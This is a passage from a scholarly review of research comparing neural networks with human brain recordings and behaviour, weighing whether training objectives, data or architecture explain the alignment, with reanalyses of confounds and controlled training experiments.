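Scalp recordings give weaker support. *Investigating the Timescales of Language Processing with EEG and Language Models* (2024) found that a model's input layer and eighth layer were related to the recordings over different time courses, and only the eighth layer showed a positive effect after 600 milliseconds. But the overall correlation between predicted and recorded signals was 0.03, so the predictions accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in the recordings.

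### Why middle layers often fit best

Goldstein and colleagues found that middle layers fit the brain recordings better than other layers across lags. In the inferior frontal gyrus, layer 22 of 48 fit best on average. If each layer corresponded to one stage in the brain, early layers should fit best soon after a word and late layers afterwards.

This is compatible with the order they report, because that order concerns when each layer reaches its *own* peak. The correlations in this example are invented:

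| | 50 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | **0.10** | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Layer 22 | 0.12 | **0.15** | 0.13 |
| Layer 45 | 0.07 | 0.10 | **0.11** |

The bold figures are the three layers' peaks, and deeper layers peak later. But layer 22 fits best at all three times. Some of Goldstein and colleagues' plots rescale every layer's peak to 1, which makes the order easy to see but hides how much better the middle layers fit. So the data support a gradual shift in timing across layers better than a one-to-one match between layers and moments.

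Middle layers also tend to fit fMRI data best. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) used scans of seven Japanese speakers in conversation and found that the average fit across the cortex peaked in the middle layers during both speaking and listening. In the primary auditory region, however, the fit during listening tended to rise again near the output.

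Some researchers still see a hierarchy in such data. *Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models with fMRI from people listening to a story and concluded that better-performing models develop more brain-like hierarchies. The general-objective hypothesis would predict this, but better-performing models usually differ in more than how well they meet their objective.

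One proposed reason for the middle-layer advantage is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways a layer's hidden states vary. This number may be much smaller than the number of entries in each hidden-state vector. In Nakagi and colleagues' data, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension strongly tended to fit the brain recordings better, as long as the model received at least four seconds of earlier dialogue. But *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), which used stories in Mandarin, English and French, found that neither intrinsic dimension nor surprisal reproduced the differences between layers. The paper suggests that the fit may come mainly from stable correspondences in the meanings of words.

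Another possibility is that the last layers do a task that people don't. They turn the hidden state into scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens, which a listener who has understood a sentence doesn't need. If so, the training objective makes the last layers less like the brain, but it could still be the reason the middle layers resemble the brain.

### Rich features or shared prediction

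In 2021, Schrimpf and others compared 43 models with brain recordings and found that GPT-2 XL fitted best. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues explain in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) that this result became evidence that the brain may be optimised to predict the next word.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, challenged that inference. They tested 97 representations from language models, translation models, word vectors and systems that label parts of speech or names on fMRI from five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. Representations that were better at predicting the next word also fit the brain better, with a correlation of 0.847 between the two measures. But brain fit correlated just as strongly (0.864) with generality, measured by how well each representation could be used to reconstruct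 the others.

They then measured how well each representation could reconstruct the activity of an English-to-German translation model. These scores had a correlation of 0.780 with how well the representations fit the brain recordings. The reasoning used for next-word prediction would imply that the brain's objective is to translate English into German, although none of the participants spoke fluent German. A more plausible explanation is that representations with a lot of information about language do well on all three measures.

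Antonello and Huth also compared two layers of GPT-2 small, the ninth, which fitted the brain best, and the twelfth, which is best at predicting the next word. They fitted one regression to each layer and one to both together. The unique contribution of the last layer is

$$R^2_{9+12} - R^2_{9}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variation explained in held-out data. If some part of the brain represented predictions of the next word, the difference should be positive there. They found no significant contribution anywhere in the cortex, and the average was slightly negative because the extra variables made the regression less accurate.

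Goldstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that early and late layers of GPT-2 XL contained information about the ECoG signal that the best middle layer lacked. The recording methods may explain the different results, because fMRI with one image every two seconds largely merges effects that are half a second apart. Antonello and Huth accept that fMRI may be too coarse to detect prediction.

Supporters of prediction in the brain have other evidence. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed fMRI from 304 people and found that adding predictions over several timescales to a language model improved its fit to the recordings. Antonello and Huth reply that information about future words can be useful even if the brain encodes it for another purpose. They argue that fitted mappings do not show that the brain predicts, but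 they leave open whether it does.

This dispute is about the brain's objective, whereas the general-objective hypothesis is about the model's. The hypothesis could be true even if the brain never predicted a word, as long as learning to predict text gave the model features that people also use. Antonello and Huth's results do weaken the idea that next-word prediction is special, since other tasks that require rich features might also teach them to a model. In a later analysis consistent with this view, *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) separated hidden states into simpler features and found that the general, primary ones, rather than those idiosyncratic to a model, predicted brain responses.

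### Untrained networks and large vectors

Larger models have longer hidden states, which give the regression more variables. This can help even an untrained network, because its random weights produce thousands of mixtures of the current word and earlier ones, and some of these will happen to correlate with the brain signal.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, measured how much this matters using two fMRI datasets and three sets of reading times. Among trained models, whose vectors had between 768 and 9,216 entries, larger ones fitted better on three of the five datasets. They then compared trained and untrained Pythia models at four depths. Larger untrained models also fitted better on four of the datasets, at every depth. The advantage of training shrank as the models grew, and on most datasets it reached zero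 at a few billion parameters.

The result undermines the claim that larger models have more brain-like representations. It is less of a problem for comparisons between layers, because a model's hidden states have the same length at every layer. Goldstein and colleagues also compressed every layer to 50 numbers, so vector length can't explain why deeper layers matched later activity.

Parra responds to such concerns by reporting that the fit survives dimensionality reduction. But according to his methods, he compressed the brain recordings to 50 components, while Lin and colleagues' objection concerns the number of variables on the model's side. His other control, which is more useful, tested three models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Their architecture and objective were similar to those of some language models, but they showed no alignment with the brain, so the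 objective is evidently not enough without suitable data. However, this control can't show which features of language matter, because a network trained on proteins has learned nothing about English.

A fitted mapping can also make the wrong model look best. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this with 20 vision models and human judgments of which object is the odd one out. It generated artificial judgments from one model at a time, fitted all 20 models to them, and found that the model that had generated the judgments did not always fit them best. The data were behavioural, but brain studies use the same kind of linear mapping.

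### Sentence length, word position and neighbouring measurements

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the datasets from the 2021 comparison to find out which information produced the fit. They focused on an fMRI dataset in which people read short passages one sentence at a time. An untrained GPT-2 XL predicted these recordings, but sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of what the model explained in one experiment and all of it in the other.

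A random network can encode sentence length because its activation function gives every token a slightly positive average. The researchers added up the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, so the total grew with the number of words. If each word contributed 0.1, a sentence of eight words would total 0.8 and one of fifteen words 1.5. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each token's position, which distinguishes sentences near the start of a passage from later ones even before training.

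Feghhi and colleagues added more features one at a time for the trained model. The table shows the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variation that the features account for.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding a fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

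So most of the fit requires little or no combining of words in context, which is the main contribution of a transformer's later layers. But knowing what words mean is part of understanding language, so the fixed word vectors are not a confound in the same sense as sentence length.

Another problem is that fMRI images taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign sentences to training and test sets at random, many test sentences have a neighbour in the training set. Feghhi and colleagues constructed variables that contained no information about language, only which measurements were close together within a passage. With random assignment, these variables predicted the recordings better than GPT-2 XL did. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) found in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*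 that scores fell from about 0.35 to 0.10 when they held out whole passages instead of single sentences. Some of that drop may reflect the difficulty of generalising to new topics.

The train-test split even affects which layers appear most brain-like. In Feghhi and colleagues' data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers did best with random assignment, but the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Parra, who used the smaller experiment from the same dataset, found that most next-word models fitted best at the final layer. If his test sentences came from the same passages as his training sentences, that could explain why his result differs from the usual pattern.

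*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, by Hadidi, Feghhi and others, extended the reanalysis. With better data splits and ridge regression, models that predicted the next word better no longer reliably fitted these datasets better. Position and word rate predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL did in two of the three datasets.

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agrees that random splits are a mistake but warns against extending the criticism to the whole field. He co-authored Goldstein and colleagues' study and says that all his work with that research group held out continuous stretches of data. The reanalysed datasets are small, with ten, five and five participants, and mostly use short, artificial texts. According to Nastase, the link between next-word prediction and brain fit does appear in recordings from about 100 people listening to or reading more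 language. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that simple features may explain less in datasets with more recordings per person.

The criticism therefore applies most strongly to high scores on those three datasets. It doesn't directly explain Goldstein and colleagues' result, because there is no obvious reason why a word's position in a sentence would make deeper layers match later brain activity.

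### What a shared order implies

A mapping succeeds when a model layer and a brain signal contain some of the same information, even if they computed it differently. When successive layers match successive moments in the brain recording, the model and the brain make that information available in a similar order. This is evidence against very different processing sequences, but it doesn't show how many steps the brain takes or what each step does. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a language area may reuse the same circuits over time, as a recurrent network does, instead of passing the signal through 48 separate stages.

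Part of the order may also be unavoidable. A listener has to recognise a word, at least roughly, before relating it to the rest of the sentence. A transformer likewise starts with the word and adds context later. Almost any system that interprets words in context would follow this order, whether it had learned to predict the next word, translate sentences or fill in gaps. Older results from vision also suggest this, since the networks that matched successive visual areas had learned to name objects.

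GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 are both transformers trained on next-token prediction, so comparing them with the brain can't show which of their shared features produces the match. The artificial layers in Goldstein and colleagues' control can't show this either, because they are blends of two layers from a trained network. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models deliberately trained to fit the brain badly lost linguistic competence. This is some experimental evidence that alignment with the brain matters to a model's abilities, but it doesn't show how the alignment arose.

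The brain and a model could go through the same stages in the same order without finding the same words hard. The lags in Goldstein and colleagues' study are averages over many words, so they don't show whether a word that GPT-2 XL resolves late also takes the brain longer. Researchers could test this with the same recordings, which are public, by using Riccio and Maturo's resolution depth to select early- and late-resolved words with the same surprisal, length and frequency. They could then check whether the brain's response peaks later for the late-resolved words.

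## Training experiments that change the objective, the data or the architecture

Since finished models can't show which of their features produces a likeness to people, some researchers train networks themselves. They keep everything fixed except one factor, train a separate network for each version of that factor, and measure how much the likeness to people changes. If $S(o,d,a)$ is the likeness of a network with objective $o$, training data $d$ and architecture $a$, the effect of changing the objective is

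$$S(o_1,d,a) - S(o_2,d,a)$$

Suppose a network trained to name the objects in a set of photographs scores 0.30, and a network with the same architecture trained to estimate distances in the same photographs scores 0.20. The photographs and the architecture can't explain the difference. Chance could, because networks with different random starting weights end up with somewhat different scores, so researchers need to train several copies of each network. The second network may also have learned its task less thoroughly. And the difference might shrink with other photographs, because the effect of the objective can depend on the data.

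Training many networks is expensive, so researchers often look for existing models that differ mainly in one respect. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compares people with existing models, but the models' training method was strongly correlated with the size of their training set, so the effect of the objective remained uncertain. An apparent advantage of transformers over convolutional networks disappeared when the comparison included only recent architectures.

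### One set of images, many tasks

A collection of networks called Taskonomy comes much closer to the ideal design. Its networks share an architecture and training images, but each learned a different visual task.

*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used the Taskonomy networks to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. Networks trained on semantic tasks, such as classifying what an image shows, predicted it best, so the objective can affect brain alignment even when nothing else changes. But networks trained on ImageNet matched V4 better than the Taskonomy networks did, whatever their architecture, which suggests that the choice of photographs mattered too.

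Other work finds that much of what a network learns doesn't depend on its task. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how much the features of one network recur in others, across a large set of networks that included 25 from Taskonomy. It concludes that no single factor explains this overlap, although the objective may have a slight effect in some groups of models. Training data made a difference in at least one comparison, between four models that differed only in their training images. The model trained on faces alone shared the least with other networks (0.056, against 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects).

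In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) linked these shared features to the human brain by separating the representations of many networks into single dimensions and comparing them with fMRI recordings. The dimensions that best matched the brain were those shared by networks with different tasks and architectures. Reducing each network to ten or fewer of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

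This supports the idea that networks converge on the structure of the world, because the brain-like part of a network is largely what it would also have learned under another objective. It also shows how little this measure of brain alignment captures. If a network can lose most of its dimensions without becoming less similar to the brain, the measure could easily miss differences that affect which images the network finds hard.

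General objectives also differ in how brain-like the resulting representations are. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* reports that a network can develop some brain-like category structure by learning only to tell individual images apart, with no category labels. It also cites work in which some other label-free objectives produced less brain-like representations than training with labels.

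When researchers compare models with human judgments instead of brain recordings, the similarity between training and test images becomes an obvious problem. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) trained one convolutional architecture with several objectives and sets of images, then compared the resulting networks with people's judgments of how similar pairs of faces looked. A network trained to recover the properties of computer-generated faces matched people's judgments particularly well for faces of that kind. A network trained to identify people did best on a different set of artificial faces. There was only one network for each objective, so the results can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training faces. Similarity judgments also don't show which faces people find hard to recognise or how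 long they take to recognise them.

### Size, amount of training and kind of image

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch. DINOv3 is a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabelled images, so it can be trained on almost any kind of picture. They varied the model size, the amount of training and the kind of image, and kept the objective the same.

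All three of their measures concern brain alignment. The encoding score is the usual correlation between recorded activity and predictions from a fitted linear mapping. The spatial score is high if deeper layers best match brain regions further from the primary visual cortex. The temporal score is high if deeper layers best match later activity in recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond precision. The temporal score does not measure how long people take to process a particular image, because it summarises responses to thousands of images at once.

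Training had a large effect, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's encoding score, averaged over the brain, from 0.03 to 0.09. Model size had a consistent but small effect, with the average rising from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Part of this increase may only reflect the longer hidden states of larger models, as in Lin and colleagues' untrained networks.

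The comparison of image types avoids that problem because the three models had the same architecture and the same amount of training. One learned from 10 million photographs of human surroundings, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. Training made all three models more similar to the brain, but the one trained on ordinary photographs scored highest on all three measures. The difference appeared even in the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges.

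Changing the training data while keeping the objective fixed still changed how closely the models resembled people, as the overlapping-constraints explanation predicts. But the people in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes and objects, which were familiar to them and to the model trained on photographs, but not to the model trained only on images of cells. Some of the cell model's disadvantage could therefore come from the choice of test images.

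The most useful result for human-like processing is that training reversed the order in which the layers matched brain responses. At the start, the spatial and temporal scores were negative, which means that the deepest layers best matched early, low-level responses. By the end, the correlation between layer number and the time of the best match was 0.96. Neighbouring layers are similar, which inflates this figure but can't explain why the sign changed. An ordered stack of layers is evidently not enough to produce the brain's order of processing. Goldstein and colleagues' recordings of people listening to a story had left open the possibility that it was enough for language.

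The three scores also developed at different speeds. The temporal score reached half of its final value after about 0.7% of training, the encoding score after 2% (roughly 800 million images) and the spatial score after 4%. Similarity to early visual areas appeared first and similarity to the prefrontal cortex last. Across regions, the time to reach half the final score correlated at 0.91 with distance from the primary visual cortex. Regions that took longer to reach that point tended to expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and to contain less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85).

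Raugel and colleagues see a parallel with how children's brains develop. But their measure may exaggerate the differences in timing between brain areas because it doesn't subtract the untrained network's score. Suppose that during training the score for a visual area rises from 0.20 to 0.40, and the score for a prefrontal area rises from 0 to 0.10 (invented figures). The visual area starts at half of its final score, while the prefrontal area has to gain 0.05 to reach half of its own. The prefrontal area would therefore count as late even if both scores rose equally steadily.

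DINOv3 is only one type of architecture. Conwell and others (2024) compared a much broader range of architectures, objectives and training images, again using brain alignment. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reports that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained under similar conditions matched the human visual system about equally well, and that the training images mattered more than the architecture. In the shape study, the apparent advantage of transformers also disappeared under a fairer comparison.

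### Whether better models are more brain-like

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, tested whether better-performing models are more aligned with the brain, as the general-objective hypothesis predicts. They compared 630 existing models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The 594 vision models processed the same photographs, and the 36 language models processed captions for them. The researchers measured alignment by comparing which photographs or captions a model represented similarly with which photographs evoked similar brain activity, rather than by fitting a mapping from model to brain.

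More capable models had higher alignment in both groups, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Shen and colleagues describe this as convergent evolution, like the camera-type eyes that vertebrates and octopuses developed separately. But the best models usually differ from the others in more than how well they achieve their training objective, as in Lei and colleagues' comparison of 14 models.

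Results differ on other measures, so a closer match on one doesn't guarantee a closer match on another. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that once networks exceed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, better object recognition goes with a worse match to a high-level visual area. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* shows that more accurate networks match human recognition behaviour better, but don't match the early visual responses of monkeys any better.

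The study of V2, an early visual area, also changes where in the network the loss applies, which the other experiments do not. Each stage has its own loss, instead of one loss at the end, and no information about errors passes back from one stage to another. The researchers also made the early losses simpler than the later ones, so that a stage with few layers could still perform its task. The resulting network was a better model of V2. Constraining the intermediate steps, which a loss on the output alone does not do, can apparently matter as much as improving the final answer.

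### Child-sized training data and the course of training

*Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models resemble people only after training on more text than a person could read. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with the same architecture and objective on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, then compared them with fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. The model trained on 100 million words already scored close to the maximum.

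Hosseini and colleagues consider 100 million words realistic for the first ten years of life, but that is near the top of the range of estimates they cite, and one recent estimate is only about 20 million. The 100 million figure also counts repeated text only once. The model processed about 1.9 billion tokens in training, so it must have gone through the same material more than ten times. Even so, the result weakens the objection that brain alignment depends on superhuman amounts of reading.

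Models that predicted text better (those with lower perplexity) also had higher brain alignment, as the general-objective hypothesis predicts. But both could result from learning more about words, and a model might learn just as much about them with another objective. Feghhi and colleagues also reanalysed these recordings, in which sentence length and position account for a good part of a trained model's score.

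Hosseini and colleagues also had reading times from 179 people who read stories one word at a time. These didn't establish whether training makes a model's difficulty more human-like, because several untrained models predicted them well above chance. The researchers concluded that success on this test probably had little to do with how a model represents the text. An untrained network still gives each word its own vector, so a mapping fitted to the reading times can presumably learn which words people read slowly. Riccio and Maturo's resolution depth is less prone to this problem because it is a single number per word.

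AlKhamissi and others (2025) tracked brain alignment during training and compared it with formal and functional competence. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal competence as getting the form of language right and functional competence as using language to accomplish something. For example, choosing "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" requires formal competence, while working out from a story who has the keys requires functional competence. According to the summary in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), brain alignment rose first, then formal competence, and functional competence only later.

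The asymmetry study measured the difference between how well a model predicts activity in the left and right hemispheres, and found a different order. This difference rose suddenly at about 10 billion tokens, together with formal competence, but didn't follow the model's progress in arithmetic or in an artificial language made of nested brackets. Different aspects of brain alignment can therefore appear at different stages of the same training run.

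Shen and colleagues also saw alignment rise early in the Pythia language models. It began to increase after about 1% of training and levelled off at around 10%, when scores on two language tests had reached only half their maximum. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher performance.

The order alone doesn't establish that, because a model's score on a multiple-choice test can stay near chance while its representations are already improving. A continuous measure of similarity may therefore rise first even if it has no special role. Within single training runs, the middle layers' alignment with the brain rose until about 10% of training and then fell moderately, although the models continued to improve at their tasks. Similarly, larger models predict text better but match human reading times less closely.

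### Reducing brain alignment on purpose

To find out whether a model needs brain-like representations, researchers can remove them and see what the model loses. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva did this with versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They continued training each model with the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}$$

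The language term is the model's usual prediction loss. For the brain term, Merlin and Toneva added an output that learned to predict fMRI recordings from the model's hidden states. Training would normally adjust the rest of the network to improve these predictions. They reversed the sign of that adjustment, so the network changed to make the recordings harder to predict. A control model went through the same procedure with the fMRI images in shuffled order, which kept its brain alignment intact.

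They then tested both models on more than 200 datasets covering areas such as syntax, meaning and reasoning. Overall, the misaligned models did worse than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it was not quite significant on one of the two sets of recordings ($p = 0.055$). On the other set, the procedure removed less of GPT-2's alignment and the results were inconsistent.

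Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A weaker interpretation is that brain recordings contain information about language, such as which words are nouns, and that removing whatever predicts the recordings from a model also removes some of this information. The model would then do worse on tests that require it, even if likeness to the brain had no importance of its own.

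In a further experiment, they trained models to fit the brain *better*. These models outperformed the controls in every setting, but the original pretrained models outperformed both in some settings. Part of the advantage over the controls may therefore exist because the extra training made the controls worse.

Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models that showed no significant difference in predicting text, although one model in each pair had much lower brain alignment. For the claim about objectives, this precondition matters more than the comparison itself. It shows that two models can both reach a low next-token loss and still differ considerably in how brain-like they are, at least on short texts and as far as the test could detect. Ordinary training may still tend to produce the more brain-like model, since it took a heavily weighted extra loss to lower the alignment of these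 models. But that tendency would come from how training proceeds and not from the loss alone.

### Realistic input and human errors

Brain alignment is only indirectly related to which inputs people find hard. *Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead compared networks against people's errors on 12 visual memory tasks. In a typical task, an observer sees one object, then another, and says whether the two match in category, identity or position. Twenty people did each task.

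Some of the networks received images, while others received symbols, mainly lists of 0s with a single 1 marking the object's category, identity or position. Both kinds learned the same tasks with the same loss, so the main planned difference was the input format. Similarity to people was measured as the trial-by-trial correlation between a model's probability of answering correctly and the share of people who answered correctly.

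Across five architectures, this correlation was on average 0.199 higher for networks that received images than for symbolic networks. The symbolic networks were also more accurate, so Bai and colleagues used versions of them from earlier in training, when their accuracy was about 80%. Higher accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain why the symbolic networks' errors were less human-like.

Next they swapped the networks' memory components, which carry information from one image to the next. They froze these components and retrained only the connections into and out of them. The table gives the correlation with people for one architecture.

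| Memory component | Symbolic input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on symbols | 0.082 | 0.446 |
| Trained on images | 0.138 | 0.452 |
| Untrained | 0.126 | 0.274 |

When the input was images, a memory component trained on symbols did practically as well as one trained on images. No component did well when the input was symbols. The human-like errors came mostly from the network's input, together with some training on the tasks.

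The geometry of the symbols explains why. Two different lists with a single one in each are always the same distance apart:

$$\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert = \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

A plane is then as far from a boat as from a face, so little in the input would lead the network to confuse some pairs of objects more than others. In images, two boats at odd angles can look less alike than a boat and a plane. These similarities affect a network that uses images, and people presumably make errors for related reasons.

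Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes more than the input format, because the networks given images used a vision model already trained on a large collection of pictures. With an untrained vision model, the networks hardly learned the tasks, and their correlation with people fell almost to zero. The similarity to people could therefore come from the earlier visual training as much as from realistic input. DINOv3 gave the most human-like errors of the vision models they tried, and CLIP models generally did better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The training objective may contribute to these differences, but the vision models also differ in their training data.

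More capable models weren't necessarily closer to people in this study either. Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more accurate than people, but the general vision-language models matched the pattern of human responses less well than most of the small networks trained on the tasks with images.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) varies the order of the training examples for people as well as networks, which is unusual. Both learned a rule with exceptions. The networks' errors were more like those of people trained in the same order than those of people trained in a different order. When the examples came in no special order, both learned the rule before the exceptions. The networks passed 60% accuracy on items that followed the rule after a median of 48 trials, and on exceptions after 144. In the first half of training, all 63 networks fell below chance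 on the exceptions, presumably because they applied the rule to them.

An exception of this kind is like a whale, which looks like a fish but isn't one. In this experiment the competing answer appears during learning, whereas Hu and colleagues found it in the layers of finished models. These networks had only three input values and never learned to predict text, so a system can give the typical answer before the right one without being trained on next-token prediction. But the researchers added noise to the networks, partly to imitate noise in human brains and partly because they expected it to make the order of examples matter more. The objective may not be enough without the noise.

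Kell and others (2018), cited in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025), reported a similar match in hearing. Their network, optimised for a task, replicated human auditory behaviour and predicted brain responses. Showing that the match depends on the task would also require a network that was trained on a less natural task, or on less natural sounds, and does not replicate the human behaviour.

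People tend to treat objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug, as more animal-like than ordinary networks do. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested networks with various properties of human vision, including sensitivity to overall shape, feedback processing and experience with language, but none showed the human bias. The study suggests that such objects matter to people in a way that the networks' training did not reflect, which again points to a role for experience and goals that a general objective does not provide.

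### Reaction times under different objectives

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared training objectives using people's response times. Seventy-two students looked at a dot in the middle of a photograph and judged whether a second dot was on the same object. The experiment used 1,020 combinations of photograph and dot position. The students were right about 90% of the time, and they were faster when both dots were on one object, especially when the dots were close together.

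Six of the nine models had the same transformer architecture. For each, Adeli and colleagues first trained a small readout to judge whether two positions in an image belong to the same object:

| Objective | Smaller training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 70.6% | 72.2% |
| Reconstruct hidden parts of the image (MAE) | 80.7% | – |
| Match the network's own outputs for different views of an image (DINO family) | 76.5% | 89.0% (DINOv2), 91.9% (DINOv3) |

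They then trained the same kind of readout to predict the human reaction times and tested it on trials left out of training. The models ranked in largely the same order. The DINO family generally predicted reaction times best, and the networks that had learned to name objects did considerably worse.

This is evidence that the objective affects how closely a model's timing resembles people's, but Adeli and colleagues say they could not fully separate the objective from other factors. The fairer comparison of objectives is in the column for smaller training sets, where the advantage over naming is 6 to 10 percentage points. The gap of about 17 to 20 points in the other column also reflects differences in data, since DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images. The same problem arose with the multi-view model VGGT.

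The models also have no processing time of their own in this test. The readout uses only the last layer and learns from human reaction times which features go with slow answers. Part of its success could come from detecting whether the dots are on the same object, because people answer faster when they are. A model that groups objects more accurately would then predict reaction times better, even if the individual images that are hard for people were not hard for the model.

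Neither Adeli and colleagues nor Hosseini and colleagues trained networks from scratch with different objectives on the same data and compared them with human response or reading times. Butkus and colleagues came close with their recurrent networks, but the only ones they compared with people were those trained with a penalty on time.

Adeli and colleagues did carry out one smaller training experiment. For every pair of small patches in an image, with feature vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, they calculated the similarity

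$$G_{ij} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

DINOv3 usually represents two patches of the same cat as more similar than a patch of the cat and a patch of the sofa. Researchers took four networks already trained to name objects and continued that training while also training them to reproduce DINOv3's similarities. All four then predicted human reaction times better, and their accuracy at grouping rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points.

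The architecture and starting weights stayed the same and the added loss used no human data, so the improvement shows that changing the objective can increase this likeness. But the similarities came from DINOv3, so the four networks also indirectly received some of what it had learned from 1.7 billion images.

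## Stimuli built to separate people from models

Networks trained in different ways often give the same answers on ordinary photographs and sentences, so agreement with people on such inputs doesn't show that a network processes them the way people do. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) give the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that relied only on traces of the camera would agree with people on nearly every photograph, but it would mistake a wolf photographed with a phone for a pet.

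Collecting more ordinary images does little to solve this problem. When *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to choices simulated from one of them, that model fitted best in less than 80% of simulations even with 4.2 million trials, and in less than half with 100,000. In a larger set of 30 models, grouped by training objective (category labels, images without labels, or images paired with text), the best-fitting model had the same type of objective as the model that generated the choices only 73.7% of the time. Researchers running a large experiment with natural images could therefore easily credit the wrong objective with producing human-like judgments. One remedy the study recommends is using stimuli on which the models disagree.

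### Controversial stimuli

A controversial stimulus is an input that two models classify differently, each with high confidence. Whatever people see in it, at least one of the models must disagree with them. If model A should see class $a$ and model B should see class $b$, Golan and colleagues score an image $x$ by

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\; 1-p_A(b\mid x),\; p_B(b\mid x),\; 1-p_B(a\mid x)\,\}$$

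Suppose model A gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.9 and the digit 3 a probability of 0.05, while model B gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.1. The score is 0.8, the smallest of the four values 0.9, 0.95 (1 − 0.05), 0.8 and 0.9 (1 − 0.1). The researchers started from random noise, changed the pixels step by step to raise the score, and aimed for at least 0.75.

In the first experiment, 30 people judged which digits they saw in 720 such images, made with nine digit classifiers. When both models used to make an image were ordinary classifiers, the image usually looked meaningless to people, although each model confidently detected a digit. In the second experiment, 60 people judged images made with seven classifiers of small photographs. In both experiments, the model that best predicted people's judgments had learned something about which images are likely, as well as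 which label belongs to each.

The second experiment helps test the effect of objectives because two of its networks had the same architecture. One learned only to classify images. The other, the Joint Energy Model, also learned to assign high likelihood to real images, and it predicted people's responses better. But it also refined its representation of each image in 20 extra steps before answering, so the objective was not the only difference. On ordinary photographs, a conventional classifier pretrained on ImageNet predicted people's responses best. No model in either experiment predicted people's responses as well as other people's responses did.

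Since then, much of the hope for human-like classifiers has rested on adversarial training. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless make a network answer wrongly. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small change $\delta$ to each training image $x$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network still gives the right label $y$:

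$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes earlier work that made this approach look promising. Small image changes altered what people saw when they were computed with adversarially trained networks, but not when they were computed with standard networks.

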